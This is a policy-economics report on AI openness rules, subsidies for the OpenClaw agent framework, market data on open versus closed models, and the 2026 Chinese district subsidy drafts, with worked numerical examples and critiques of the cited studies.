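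A government might require openness, given how much good it does at k = 0.058. Xu and colleagues consider a law that makes the developer open fully from the first period. Within the range of k they study, a fully open developer cannot keep the customer at either fee, so it has no reason to charge a low fee to build up the customer's experience. It charges the high fee instead.

If the developer would have chosen Harvest anyway, the law changes nothing. If it would have chosen Defend, it would have charged the high fee anyway, so the customer gets more openness at the same price and society gains. If it would have chosen Dominate, the law causes the fee to rise. The paper calls this result an "openness trap" when the harm from the higher fee outweighs the benefit of openness.

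With the values used above and no subsidy, the law makes society worse off overall only when k is above about 0.276, and the analysis covers values of k only up to 0.286. At k = 0.28, the developer would have chosen an openness of 1.43 without the law. The law raises this by only 0.07, but the fee rises from 0.8 to 2.5 and first-period adaptation falls from 5.10 to 3.13. At k = 0.184, the developer would have chosen an openness of only 0.63. The fee rises by the same amount, but first-period adaptation falls only from 3.42 to 3.13. Second-period adaptation rises from 8.56 to 13.13 because the published material makes the rival's AI model much cheaper to adapt, and society gains overall.

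The trap is also sensitive to how useful the customer's experience is with another AI model. In one extension, part of the experience carries over to the rival. At the values the paper uses there, the trap disappears once the coefficient for this transferable learning exceeds about 0.005, while k itself can be as high as 0.267. In another extension, published material is less useful for adapting the rival's AI model, and the trap disappears when that usefulness falls to two-thirds of its original strength.

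The results change again if the rival has to pay to enter the market. The established developer may then publish so little that entry isn't worthwhile, and charge the high fee in both periods. In the paper's example, compulsory openness ends this exclusion and raises welfare, even after subtracting the cost of entry. When entry is cheap, however, compulsory openness can do more harm than in the basic game, because the rival also spends money to enter. On balance, the openness trap is possible, but it is a weak general argument against openness rules.

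### When a developer can refuse

In that game the developer always obeys the law. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) instead lets the developer disobey and pay a penalty. The EU's AI Act exempts open-source AI models from some documentation duties, so regulators have to decide how open an AI model must be to qualify. In the paper, the penalty can be the cost of meeting the duties that open developers are exempt from.

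The regulator sets an openness threshold T between 0 and 1 and a penalty p for falling short of it. A developer and a customer first bargain over how to split the revenue. The developer then chooses its openness, and the customer decides how much to improve the AI model. Openness lowers the customer's cost of improving it and gives the developer a better reputation, but the developer loses fee income. Comparing a closed AI model with one that just meets the threshold, the developer complies if

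p ≥ T[α₀ + (δ − ε − h)α₁]

Here α₀ is the AI model's initial performance and α₁ is its performance after the customer's improvements. The share of revenue that a closed developer keeps is δ, the developer's reputational benefit from openness is ε, and the cost of hosting is h.

Suppose a closed developer keeps half the revenue, ε is 0.15, h is 0.01 and the customer improves the AI model very little. To persuade the developer to open the model, the penalty must be at least 1.34T if performance is 1 and at least 6.7T if performance is 5. A penalty that persuades the maker of a weak AI model to open it may therefore be one that the maker of a strong model simply pays to stay closed.

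Qiu and colleagues find that a moderate rule can benefit both the developer and the customer when the AI model starts out weak, because the customer's improvements then add enough revenue to make up for what the developer gives up by opening the model. When the model starts out strong, the rule can still increase openness and performance, but the customer gains at the developer's expense. If the threshold is too high relative to the penalty, the developer keeps the model closed and pays the penalty, so the rule achieves nothing. If both the threshold and the penalty are too high, the developer withdraws the model from the market.

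The two papers describe different ways an openness rule can fail. In Xu and colleagues' game, the developer complies and raises its fee, while in Qiu and colleagues' game, it may not comply at all. Qiu and colleagues' game has no rival and no later period, so it cannot produce an openness trap. They also treat openness as generally beneficial, but acknowledge that a regulator would have to weigh safety risks.

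A grant of p for opening gives a developer much the same reason to open as a penalty of p for staying closed. Unlike the penalty, the grant doesn't make the developer want to leave the market. However, it costs taxpayers money, and some of that money will go to developers that would have opened anyway.

### Who gains when the framework is free

OpenClaw is free, so grants for using it probably benefit the companies that sell its complements, such as servers and model calls, as well as the firms that receive the grants. This is an inference from theory, and the size of the sellers' gain depends on how their prices change.

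In a competitive market, economists have a simple rule for this. Elasticity is the percentage by which the quantity bought or sold changes when the price changes by 1%. For a small subsidy, the buyers' share of the benefit is

supply elasticity / (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

with both measured as positive numbers. If supply elasticity is 3 and demand elasticity is 1, buyers keep 75% of the subsidy. If supply elasticity is only 0.5, they keep a third. If sellers cannot increase supply at all, the price rises by the full subsidy and buyers keep nothing.

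Computing power for AI has been scarce at times. *Oh Why Not*, a 2026 Linux Magazine editorial, describes how demand from AI customers led Amazon's cloud business, AWS, to raise prices for blocks of specialised chips. When supply is that tight, a large national subsidy would probably raise prices further, including for customers who don't receive the subsidy. One city district's grants are too small to affect the price of chips, but a host can still gain from the grants, because each extra customer adds to its profit if the price exceeds the cost of serving them.

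Cloud hosting isn't a fully competitive market either. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025) reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold two-thirds of the market and describes how they use private discounts and credits to charge customers different prices. Private pricing makes it hard to detect when a host captures a subsidy. A host that knows a customer has a grant can offer a smaller discount without changing its published price, so officials would need to see the actual bills.

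Hosts can also gain after a grant ends. The OECD lists fees for moving data out and a lack of common standards among the things that make it costly to leave a cloud provider. A firm that sets up its agent with a subsidised host may therefore stay when it has to pay the full price. Kshirsagar and Chen (2026), in *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap*, think the most likely outcome for AI is that such switching costs keep the established companies dominant even when better alternatives appear. They also argue that AI chips have short useful lives, so new competitors could not build cheaply on old equipment if the present boom ended.

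The AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* goes further and argues that the quickest way to profit from AI is through extra demand for cloud services. The institute strongly criticises large technology companies, but its basic point doesn't depend on its politics. A cloud company can profit from many agent projects that fail, because customers still pay for the computing power. This helps explain why Chinese cloud companies were so quick to offer OpenClaw.

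Sellers of AI models are probably in a weaker position than hosts. OpenClaw keeps its memory and skills outside the AI model, so much of what a user builds up remains useful with another model. In the game's terms, much of the learning is transferable, which makes customers harder to keep. However, an agent that works well with Claude may need new instructions and testing before it works equally well with a DeepSeek model. Xu and colleagues cite research in which rewording instructions without changing their meaning changed how AI models ranked against each other. They also cite a survey of 100 chief information officers, which found that investment in agents and instructions could make switching more expensive.

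A company that sells both hosting and its own AI models can profit from both, and it may also own the application. Xu and colleagues find that when a developer and its customer merge, the fee between them disappears and they adapt the AI model more at first. But if the merged company stops considering rival AI models, it may miss one that would have been cheaper to adapt. In their game, merging therefore benefits society only when experience with the original AI model is valuable enough.

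### Assumptions that limit the results

In Xu and colleagues' game, the customer cannot run the AI model on its own computers or rent it from another host. This is the game's most serious limitation for open-weight models, because a permissive licence would allow both, and a developer that raised its fee from 0.8 to 2.5 would lose business to cheaper hosts. The harmful result therefore applies best to closed models and to services whose extra features other hosts cannot copy.

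The game also has only one customer, who receives the subsidy. A real developer usually sells to many customers at published prices. If a district's grants went to 1% of them, the developer would have little reason to change its fee or its openness for everyone. The result is more relevant to national programmes, or to contracts with a separate price for each customer.

In each period, the customer considers only that period's profit and ignores that using the AI model now will make it cheaper to adapt later. A customer that planned ahead might adapt more in the first period, or adapt less to avoid lock-in. Either would change the points at which the developer switches strategy.

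In the game, the two AI models are equally capable, so only fees and adaptation costs matter. If the rival's model were much better, the customer might leave no matter how much experience it had. The rival always charges the low fee, and research spending is fixed, although a developer that earned more from subsidised customers might spend more on improving its model. The developer might also choose differently with several periods or several rivals, and the paper leaves both cases to future research.

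The most useful thing still to learn is how much experience with one AI model helps with another. Xu and colleagues have proposed, but not yet run, an experiment to measure this. Researchers would randomly assign similar teams different amounts of practice with one model, then ask them to adapt either that model or a rival company's to a new task of the same difficulty. The savings from practice would show how strong the lock-in is when teams adapt the same model, and how much of the learning carries over when they adapt the rival's.

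## Measured effects: what data on open software and open models show

Researchers have many estimates of what open-source software is worth but far fewer of the effects of government support for it. Since 2025 they have also studied open AI models.

### The cost of replacing open-source software

The best-known estimate comes from *The Value of Open Source Software*, a working paper by Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou, which values widely used open-source software at $4.15 billion on the supply side and $8.8 trillion on the demand side (abstract, quoted in Willison 2024). The supply-side figure is the cost of writing all of the software again once. The demand-side figure is the cost if every company had to write its own copy of each package it uses, according to Nagle's summary in Open Path's *Questioning the value of open source software*. Tidelift's *Eight trillion dollars the new valuation of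 open source* reports that the researchers measured the size of the code and used data scraped from websites to find out which software was in use.

The larger figure is about 2,100 times the smaller one, so it counts a typical piece of code about that many times. Companies would not really repeat the work that often. If a popular package disappeared, somebody would rewrite it and sell copies, or several companies would share the cost. The paper's claim that firms would have to spend 3.5 times as much on software has the same weakness. The Linux Foundation, which promotes open source, sponsored the research.

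Five percent of open-source developers created 96% of the demand-side value, so a government programme that spread its money evenly across projects would spend little of it on the code that companies depend on.

A broader European Commission study, published in 2021, compared contributions to open-source code with economic output across countries. Its researchers estimated that EU companies invested about €1 billion in open source in 2018 and that the European economy gained between €65 billion and €95 billion. They also predicted that 10% more contributions would raise GDP by 0.4% to 0.6%. They concluded that the benefits "greatly outweigh the costs", as quoted in the NZ Herald's *NZ Government must change approach to procurement*. But a return of at least 65 to 1 is suspiciously high. A growing technology industry probably increases both a country's code and its GDP, which makes the effect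 of the code itself hard to isolate.

For AI, both studies are history, because they value ordinary software rather than models that are expensive to train and run.

### Replacement cost, savings and welfare

Suppose ten firms use a free program that cost 100 to write. The program is worth 70 to each of six firms and 15 to each of the other four. A company also sells an equally good closed program for 40 and can make more copies at no cost. If the free program disappeared, the six firms would buy the closed one and the other four would do without.

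| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement cost if somebody rewrites the program once | 1 × 100 | 100 |
| Replacement cost if every firm rewrites it | 10 × 100 | 1,000 |
| Savings from not buying the closed program | 6 × 40 | 240 |
| Welfare, meaning the gain to society as a whole | 4 × 15 | 60 |

The second figure is more than double what the program is worth to all ten firms, which is 480. The six firms save 240, but the seller loses the same amount, so society gains only because four more firms can use the program. A government might still care about the 240 if the users are at home and the seller is abroad, which may be one reason governments outside the United States like open models.

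Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou estimated replacement cost. The newer work on AI mostly estimates savings.

### What users of open models could save

*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) uses data from OpenRouter, a company that lets developers reach hundreds of models through one account. Between May and September 2025, open models handled about 21% of the tokens on OpenRouter but brought in 4% of the revenue. Open models cost an average of $0.23 per million tokens, compared with $1.86 for closed models.

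Nagle and Yue then estimated how much customers could have saved by switching to open models. For each closed model in each week of that summer, they looked for an open model that was both cheaper and better on a standard test. For example, the open model Qwen 235B beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on a test of graduate-level science questions and cost $0.18 per million tokens instead of $2.00. When they found such a model, they calculated the cost of moving all of the closed model's use to it. Across four tests and three ways of choosing among the open models, total spending would have fallen by between 57% and 80%, with a median of about 71%.

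Nagle and Yue applied the median to an estimate of the whole market, $35.1 billion for 2025, and arrived at savings of $24.8 billion. The market estimate is fragile because it starts from a survey-based figure of $8.6 billion for the first half of the year and assumes exponential growth, so spending in the second half would have to be three times as high. If spending had stayed the same, the savings would be about $12 billion. They also made two larger estimates of the market and described all three as rough.

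The calculation also assumes that customers lose nothing by switching. Nagle and Yue list possible losses, including the work of rewriting instructions for a new model and the lack of an established company to hold responsible when something goes wrong. If these losses are real, part of the $24.8 billion paid for something customers wanted. Some of the closed models also had cheaper and better closed rivals, so customers could have saved some of the money without open models.

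Nagle and Yue estimated how much open models were already saving their users by calculating the extra cost of switching them to the cheapest closed model that was at least as good. The savings across the market were between $0.35 billion and $1.23 billion, far less than the possible savings. Neither figure includes what people gain from adapting open models, or any pressure open models put on closed models' prices.

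The price gap between open and closed models is well established. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, compared 152 models and found that open ones were about 87% cheaper than closed ones with the same test scores, after allowing for other differences such as how much text a model can take in. They could not say how much of the gap reflects qualities that the tests miss.

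### From a fifth of tokens to three quarters

By late 2026 many developers had switched to open-weight models. According to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026), these models handled 31% of the platform's tokens in the first week of December 2025 and 78% in the week of 23 November 2026. Kitson (2026), in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, reported a similar change on Vercel's gateway, a service of the same kind, where open-weight models handled 56% of tokens in August.

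Closed models took nearly three quarters of the money spent on OpenRouter. Combined with the token shares, this means customers paid roughly ten times as much per token for closed models as for open ones. A developer interested in who earns the revenue would therefore see the market very differently from a government interested in which models people rely on.

Customers have probably made some of the savings that Nagle and Yue described. The average price on OpenRouter fell from $0.88 to $0.14 per million tokens between January and November 2026. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (2026) reported in *OpenRouter年度报告* that OpenRouter attributed 28% of the fall to customers moving to cheaper open-weight models and 33% to the reuse of stored input. But paid use grew 52-fold over the same months. Much of that work might never have happened at the old prices, so it could be worth much less to customers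 than it would have cost on a closed model.

Token counts also overstate open models' share of finished work if developers use those models mainly for agents. Agents repeatedly send the same conversation to the model, and by November they accounted for 79% of OpenRouter's tokens but only 21% of its requests.

OpenRouter is not a representative sample of the market. Its customers are mostly app developers, many of them at young companies, and it was small until recently. It handled 127 trillion tokens in the year to November 2025, while Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry handled 100 trillion in a single quarter of that year, according to Demirer and colleagues. Large companies often buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, so OpenRouter's data miss much of their closed-model use. The data also exclude open models that companies run on their own machines.

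Even studies of the same platform disagree. Nagle and Yue estimate open models' share at 15 to 30% in the summer of 2025, while Demirer and colleagues estimate that it reached 45% in August and fell back to 25% in December. The two teams may have treated free requests or particular models differently. A government that wanted to know how much of its economy runs on open models would have to survey companies itself.

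### Why downloads are not market share

Most claims about which open models are winning rest on downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 language models and counted 2.04 billion downloads by March 2026, six times as many as a year earlier. Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads and American models had 723 million. Alibaba's Qwen alone had 942 million, about twice as many as Meta's Llama.

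Lambert and Brand also counted derivatives, which are new models made by adapting an existing one. Qwen was the starting point for 69% of new derivatives in February 2026, up from 1% in January 2024. A derivative takes some effort to make, so it is better evidence of interest than a download. But it may still have no users, and Lambert and Brand counted any with more than five downloads.

Download counts record how often a file is requested, which can differ greatly from how much a model is used. A company's test server that fetches a small model every night for a year would add 365 downloads even if nobody ever used the model, while a hosting company that fetches a large model once and serves it to a million people would add one. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) reports that the inference engine vLLM automatically downloads OPT-125M, an old Meta model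 that hardly anyone uses, as part of its software tests.

Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked. In February 2026, six small Qwen models had as many downloads as all the models from six rival organisations, including OpenAI and NVIDIA. When Lambert and Brand compared models only with others of similar size, two large American ones, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super, did exceptionally well, and DeepSeek's V3.2 fell below the norm.

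The counting rule can change who ranks first. Longpre and colleagues used Hugging Face's internal records for 851,000 models of all kinds, including image generators, and counted at most one download per user per day. Among models less than a year old in August 2025, a community account that repackages other developers' models for personal computers had 16.4% of downloads, DeepSeek had 9.6%, and Qwen had 4.6%.

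Closed models can't be downloaded, so download counts can't show how open models compare with them. Surveys can cover both, but they usually measure whether a company uses a model, not how much. In *Open Source AI is Transforming the Economy*, Nagle (2025) reported that 63% of companies used open models, a figure from a review that Meta commissioned. That 63% could include both companies that tried Llama once and companies that run their whole business on it.

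Longpre and colleagues also found that models with disclosed training data fell from 79% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025. Publicly funded projects such as OLMo are therefore trying to provide information that the most popular developers increasingly leave out, though the figures don't show how many users want it.

### Why companies release their models

How many extra model releases a grant produces depends on what companies already gain from releasing models. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, tried to estimate this gain by studying 95 open models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI between July 2023 and October 2025. They scored each model's openness from 0 to 1 by averaging six items, such as the licence and the disclosure of training data.

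Their first step was to see how openness affects adoption, which they measured by the number of developers building on a model each month. If q is the model's test score on a scale from 0 to 1, the effect of openness on the logarithm of adoption is

6.453 − 14.923q

For the median model, which had a q of 0.169, raising one of the six items by half a point is associated with about 39% more adoption. For the best model, with a q of 0.575, the same increase is associated with about 16% less adoption. Jamison and Yu suggest that the best models need so much computing power that few developers can run them, whatever the licence allows.

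The second step compared 62 models with their successors. Having 100 more developers build on a model was associated with an increase of about 0.05 in its successor's score, perhaps because the company learned from their work.

In the third step, Jamison and Yu assumed that each company chooses the openness that brings it the most profit over time. At that point, the cost of being slightly more open must equal the benefit:

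cost = φX₁ + νX₂

Here X₁ is the extra adoption now, X₂ is the resulting improvement in the next model, and φ and ν are the values the company places on each. On average, the value of the extra adoption covered less than half of the cost, so companies would be opening their models mainly for what they expect to gain later. Only Alibaba showed a clear short-term benefit, which makes sense because it sells cloud hosting.

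The result is less certain than it sounds. Nobody can observe the cost of openness, so Jamison and Yu calculated it by assuming that φ was 2.5. They then estimated φ from the equation and got 0.03. They tried repeating the calculation until the two values agreed, but it did not converge. Starting from 1 or 5 instead changed the size of the estimates enormously, though later benefits still came out larger. The equation also leaves out other motives, such as hurting a rival or pleasing a government. It is reasonable to conclude that immediate income does not explain why these companies open their models, but the "less than half" figure is too uncertain to base a budget on.

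If Jamison and Yu are right about the motive, a grant to one of these five companies would mostly pay for releases the company would have made anyway. The supply of open models would also depend on companies expecting later benefits, and a company that stopped expecting them could stop publishing weights within one generation of models.

*Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) presents a theory in which the companies most likely to open their models own more than a few, but not most, of the possible products. In this theory, a company gains from openness when outsiders improve its model and it can use the improved model in its own products. A company with few products gains little from this and prefers to sell access. A company that owns most of the possible products has such large resources that outside help hardly matters.

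Even a company as large as Meta counts as "in between", because language models have so many uses that it owns only a modest share of the products they could improve. In Habibi's data, large technology companies were about 20% more likely than other businesses to open a model, which fits the first half of the prediction. The data can't be used to test the second half, because no company is big enough yet.

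Habibi also found that models with a 10-point lead over the best existing open model on a 100-point test were 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to be released openly. Companies seem to keep the models they could sell for the most. A government subsidy is therefore more likely to change what gets released if it targets frontier models, which companies are least willing to give away.

Releasing models openly may also help research. Habibi recorded more research activity among language-model specialists after Meta released the first LLaMA model in February 2023. But ChatGPT had appeared less than three months earlier and probably drew many of the same people into the same work.

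### When a company joins a project

The evidence on crowding out in open-source AI concerns companies rather than governments. Haese and Peukert examined 13,740 open-source AI projects on GitHub before and after a new company began contributing. Contributions from outsiders rose and stayed higher for the following year, and the projects' owners also contributed more. This happened in both volunteer-run and company-run projects.

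The finding fits Reisinger and colleagues' theory that one contribution can encourage others, but doesn't prove the theory, because companies tend to join projects that are already becoming popular. If Tencent assigns staff to OpenClaw just as the program becomes famous, contributions will rise whether or not Tencent's staff do anything useful. The number of contributions is also a poor measure of their quality.

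Haese and Peukert studied Microsoft's decision to build its Edge browser on Chromium, Google's open-source browser code. Many new contributors joined the project, and reports of security flaws rose sharply, along with fixes. More people may have been looking for flaws, so the rise does not necessarily mean the code became less secure. They also warn that a single sponsor can still harm a project. The Elasticsearch search engine's community split after the company behind it changed the software's licence in 2021.

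A foundation may reduce that risk. Nagle and Yue found that corporate contributions to PyTorch, a widely used program for building AI models, increased after Meta gave it to the Linux Foundation, with chip makers contributing especially heavily. That is encouraging for the OpenClaw Foundation, but a company that joins a project, unlike a government that pays for one, usually needs the software to work and sends its own programmers.

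### The French procurement rule

The closest thing to an experiment on government support took place in France. In September 2012 the prime minister issued Circulaire 5608, guidelines promoting open-source software across public administration, according to ESP Wiki's *Harvard 2019 study on government technology policy effects*. In *Government Technology Policy, Social Value, and National Competitiveness*, Nagle (2019) treated the change as an unexpected jump in demand and compared France with the rest of the EU.

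The comparison subtracts the change in similar countries from the change in France. For example, if French contributions rose from 100 to 160 while contributions in similar countries rose from 100 to 130, the estimated effect would be 30. Nagle also used synthetic control, which compares France with a weighted average of other countries, with the weights chosen to match France's record before the rule.

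Nagle estimated that the rule led to nearly 600,000 more open-source contributions a year from France. Paying programmers to write them would have cost about $20 million a year, or roughly $33 each, so most must have been small. The number of companies using open source grew by an extra 0.6 to 5.4% a year, a range that APELL's *Open source in numbers* also cites. Nagle found that the rule had a larger effect on the number of new technology companies, increasing it by 9 to 18% a year, and that it reduced software patents by 5 to 16% a year.

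The result on contributions is the most convincing, because public agencies that adopt open-source software need people to fix and extend it. The size of the effect on new companies is harder to believe. France began a national campaign for start-ups, called French Tech, in late 2013, and a comparison with other countries cannot easily separate the effects of the two policies. Because only France changed its rule, anything else peculiar to France in those years could also have affected the result. Nagle's figures also don't show whether the agencies ended up with better or worse software.

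The French result applies better to agent frameworks than to models. An agency that uses OpenClaw may fix a bug and send the fix to the project. An agency that uses an open-weight model has no similar way to improve it, since the developer trains the next version privately. A procurement rule might still help a model's developer by creating customers for its paid services.

Nagle's *Open Source Software and Firm Productivity* (2019) is more relevant to grants that pay firms to adopt software. Nagle found that a 1% increase in a firm's use of free open-source software raised its productivity by 0.002 to 0.008%. For a firm that adds 10 million yuan of value a year, using 10% more open-source software would therefore bring in 2,000 to 8,000 yuan. Only firms that already had the right complements, such as technical skills, gained, and large firms gained less. If agents are similar, a grant for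 hosting will achieve very little at a firm where nobody can set up the program.

### No measurement yet of an AI subsidy

None of these studies measures the effect of a subsidy for open-source AI. The French rule concerned ordinary software, and the research on AI models covers companies and customers acting without a grant. In June 2025 Nagle listed the return on investment in open-source AI, for both countries and companies, as a question that still needed research.

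A government could measure some effects of a subsidy cheaply. If a district has more suitable applicants than it can fund, it can choose recipients by lottery and track both the winners and the losers. Suppose it gives 10,000 yuan to each of 100 firms, and a year later 60 of them are using an agent, compared with 45 of 100 firms that lost the lottery. The grants would have produced 15 extra users at about 67,000 yuan each. Officials could also compare the two groups' hosting bills to see whether hosts charged the winners more.

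Lotteries work less well for production subsidies, because a government may fund only one or two large models. It could instead ask applicants for their plans before announcing the winners, then check which rejected projects went ahead with other money.

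## A case record: the Chinese district subsidies for OpenClaw in 2026

In March 2026, Chinese districts and cities began offering money to firms that used OpenClaw. Their drafts detail what a subsidy for adopting a free AI agent program can pay for. Nine months later, nobody appears to have published what the subsidies achieved.

### Who offered what

On Friday 6 March, Tencent's engineers installed OpenClaw for people who queued outside the company's headquarters in Shenzhen. *‘Raise a lobster’* (Gordon, 2026) put the queue at nearly 1,000 people and explained that Chinese users call running an agent "raising a lobster", after the program's logo. The next day Longgang, the Shenzhen district where Huawei has its headquarters, published ten draft measures and, according to Coinlive, asked for comments until 6 April.

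Caixin's *Chinese Cities Race to Build AI-Agent Hubs Around OpenClaw* (2026) reported that Wuxi's high-tech zone followed on 9 March, and the city of Changshu published its own draft that evening. Hefei's high-tech zone and Longhua, another Shenzhen district, joined on 10 March. Qixia and Jiangning in Nanjing had policies by 11 March, and Xiaoshan in Hangzhou by 16 March. Shanghai held a developer competition instead.

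Press accounts often describe the same sum in different ways. Gordon described Longgang's 10 million yuan as a grant for one-person companies. In the official text, 龙岗区政府's *深圳市龙岗区支持OpenClaw&OPC发展的若干措施*, it is the upper limit on an equity investment, so a public fund would own part of the company. Zhang reported in *China’s Shenzhen District, Wuxi Hi-Tech Zone Seek to Tap OpenClaw AI Popularity* that one-person companies in Wuxi could receive 300,000 yuan a year. In Xinhua's compilation of the drafts, republished by 环球网 as *多地宣布下场“养龙虾”*, that money can only cover the use of the zone's own computing platform.

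The table's terms for Longgang come from its official text, and those for Wuxi and Changshu come from Xinhua's compilation. Hefei's terms come from the newspaper 中国证券报 (2026) and Longhua's from Shenzhen Daily's *Longhua unveils draft policy to accelerate AI agent industry* (2026). One US dollar was worth about 6.9 yuan.

| Place and date | Who could claim | For what | Upper limit in yuan |
|---|---|---|---|
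| Longgang, 7 March | Firms buying or building an OpenClaw agent | Up to 40% of the project's cost | 2 million a year per firm |
| Longgang | Developers | Key code, skills for local industries, or applications for robots and similar devices | 2 million |
| Longgang | Early-stage one-person companies | Equity investment | 10 million |
| Wuxi, 9 March | Cloud platforms | The full cost of free installation and toolkits | 1 million |
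| Wuxi | Selected demonstration projects | 20% of what the firm spent on technology and products | 2 million |
| Wuxi | Developers of key technologies such as robots | Technical breakthroughs made with OpenClaw or similar tools | 5 million |
| Changshu, 9 March | Projects serving manufacturers | Up to 30% of the project's cost | 1 million a year per firm |
| Changshu | Platforms offering free installation and training | A subsidy for the service | 3 million |
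| Changshu | One-person companies chosen for talent programmes | Combined support | 6 million |
| Hefei, 10 March | OpenClaw and similar projects | Vouchers for computing power | 10 million |
| Longhua, 10 March | Key agent projects | Financial support | 20 million |

Hefei's maximum subsidy is uncertain. 中国证券报 listed 1 million yuan for training text and 2 million for model vouchers on top of 10 million, which would make the maximum 13 million. Jiemian News' *Chinese cities race to attract AI startups amid OpenClaw boom* treated 10 million as the limit for all support combined.

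### How far a 40% grant goes

Longgang called its main grant a voucher for "OpenClaw digital employees". A firm can receive up to 40% of a project's cost, with a limit of 2 million yuan a year, so the limit applies once the project costs more than 5 million yuan.

A project costing 1 million yuan could receive 400,000, but one costing 8 million could receive only 2 million, a quarter of its cost, and the firm would pay for any further spending itself. If the firm instead split the 8 million evenly over two years, it could claim 1.6 million each year, or 3.2 million in all.

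Few one-person companies would come near the cap. Gordon found engineers charging only 500 yuan to install OpenClaw on site. The large grants suit an established manufacturer that pays a supplier to connect agents to its ordering or inspection systems.

Suppose a project costs 1 million yuan and would save the firm 800,000. The firm would lose 200,000 without a grant and gain 200,000 with the full grant of 400,000, so the grant has additionality. But the project still costs 200,000 more than it saves. If taxation costs society an extra 30 yuan for every 100 raised, as in the earlier example, funding the grant adds another 120,000. The project is then worthwhile only if other people gain at least 320,000 from it. They might if other firms could learn from it, but Longgang did not require grant-holders to publish what they had learned.

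A percentage grant also makes customers less careful about price. If the supplier raised its price from 1 million to 1.2 million, the customer's bill would rise from 600,000 to 720,000 and the district would pay the remaining 80,000 of the increase. Once the grant reached its cap, the customer would pay all of any further increase, so suppliers probably have more room to raise prices on small and medium-sized projects.

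Longgang was already subsidising some of the same spending. Its earlier AI programme, set out in 龙岗区政府's *深圳市龙岗区关于支持人工智能产业引领高质量发展若干措施*, offered firms up to half the cost of computing services, capped at 20 million yuan. If 600,000 yuan of the 1 million yuan project was for computing that qualified under that programme, the firm could already have claimed 300,000 yuan. If it had to choose between the two grants, the new one would give it only 100,000 yuan more.

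It is unclear which grants a firm could combine. Longgang also offered projects it selected as demonstrations 30% of their cost, up to 1 million yuan. The rule against claiming twice appears at the end of the measure on competition prizes and may apply only to that measure. If so, a firm could recover 70% of its costs by combining grants.

### One-person companies and jobs

A one-person company, or OPC, is a business whose founder uses AI tools to do work that would otherwise need employees. Longgang said its purpose was to help such companies grow, and only the first four of its ten measures mention OpenClaw. The others cover housing, office space, computing power, investment, exports and prizes.

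Shenzhen's two-year plan for one-person companies (OPCs) took effect on 1 January, before the OpenClaw craze. Shenzhen Daily's *Shenzhen Action Plan for Building a Pioneer AI OPC Entrepreneurship Ecosystem (2026-2027)* (2026) reports that the city wanted more than ten OPC communities by the end of 2027. Longgang's draft put that plan into practice, with OpenClaw as a popular product to promote.

Districts also hoped to create jobs. Nikkei Asia's *OpenClaw becomes latest AI craze for China's local governments* linked interest in one-person companies to worries about unemployment during an economic slowdown. The grants could easily work against that aim, because the same draft that helps a jobless graduate start a company also pays a factory to buy "digital employees". An office worker who had just tried OpenClaw told Nikkei that many people would lose their jobs because of it. Longgang set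 no target for net job creation.

The subsidies were also meant to attract firms from elsewhere. Longgang offered graduates up to 100,000 yuan to move their official residence there, and offered new one-person companies two months of free housing. Wuxi offered start-ups up to three years rent-free. Changshu subsidised high-speed rail travel to and from Shanghai.

### Why the districts copied each other

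China's annual government work report had just called for new forms of an "intelligent economy" and, according to CnTechPost's *Chinese local governments roll out subsidies to attract OpenClaw AI developers*, mentioned AI agents for the first time. Local officials therefore had a national goal to show progress on, and OpenClaw was already widely discussed.

An anonymous official in an eastern province told Nikkei she thought many of the policies followed the trend, and that officials had to keep talking about AI because "otherwise you may appear to lag behind". Her province had little AI industry, so the only realistic course was to find more uses for the technology. This is one official's opinion, but it helps explain why districts offered adoption subsidies, since most lack people who could build an agent but can still pay firms to use one.

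*China's OpenClaw push* (Cheng, 2026) argues that districts were competing on a new measure of success: the number of agents running and the computing power they consume, instead of the number of firms and workers. Districts can raise the new figures quickly, but an agent that repeats a failed task all night uses a lot of computing power and produces nothing.

Competition between districts can also waste public money. Suppose a start-up would bring 1 million yuan in taxes and other benefits to whichever district it chose. If Wuxi offered it 300,000, Changshu would still gain by offering 400,000. The bidding could continue until the founder received nearly the whole million, and China would still have only one start-up. The bidding does some good if it brings a founder closer to useful suppliers, such as Longgang's electronics manufacturers, but free rent does little to match founders with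 the districts that suit them.

Cheng found that the districts used nearly identical policies. Almost all offered free installation, cheap computing power and OPC communities. If the policies had differed, the subsidies could also have served as an experiment.

### Little money for shared code or security

Most of Longgang's measures subsidise adoption or business costs. Users receive the 40% voucher, the demonstration award, the free computing time, a 50% discount on data services for OpenClaw projects, and a 30% subsidy for "lobster boxes", storage devices sold with an agent ready to run.

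The first measure pays up to 2 million yuan for contributing key code to international open-source communities, publishing skills for local industries on a trading platform, or building applications for robots and similar devices. Only the payment for code contributions clearly subsidises the production of a public good, because developers could sell the skills and keep the applications private.

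Wuxi offered up to 1 million yuan to manufacturers that led open-source laboratories or set open-source standards. It also offered outstanding OpenClaw contributors a living allowance of up to 120,000 yuan if they started their first business in the zone. The allowance would pay them to move but would not require them to keep maintaining OpenClaw.

Nobody can calculate what share of the subsidies went to shared code, because Longgang set no total budget for any measure. Code played a small role because free-riding between governments is worst for small ones such as districts. Longgang gets only a tiny part of the benefit of an OpenClaw repair, whereas a firm that installs an agent there counts towards the district's own results.

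Longgang's ten measures contain nothing on security. Wuxi would require OpenClaw installations to pass a domestic compatibility check. It would also require cloud platforms to give agents only the permissions they need, block access to sensitive folders and hold regular attack drills. These are conditions rather than payments, and they could prevent a good deal of harm at little public cost if somebody enforced them. Changshu promised some support to companies that certified the safety of skills, but did not specify an amount.

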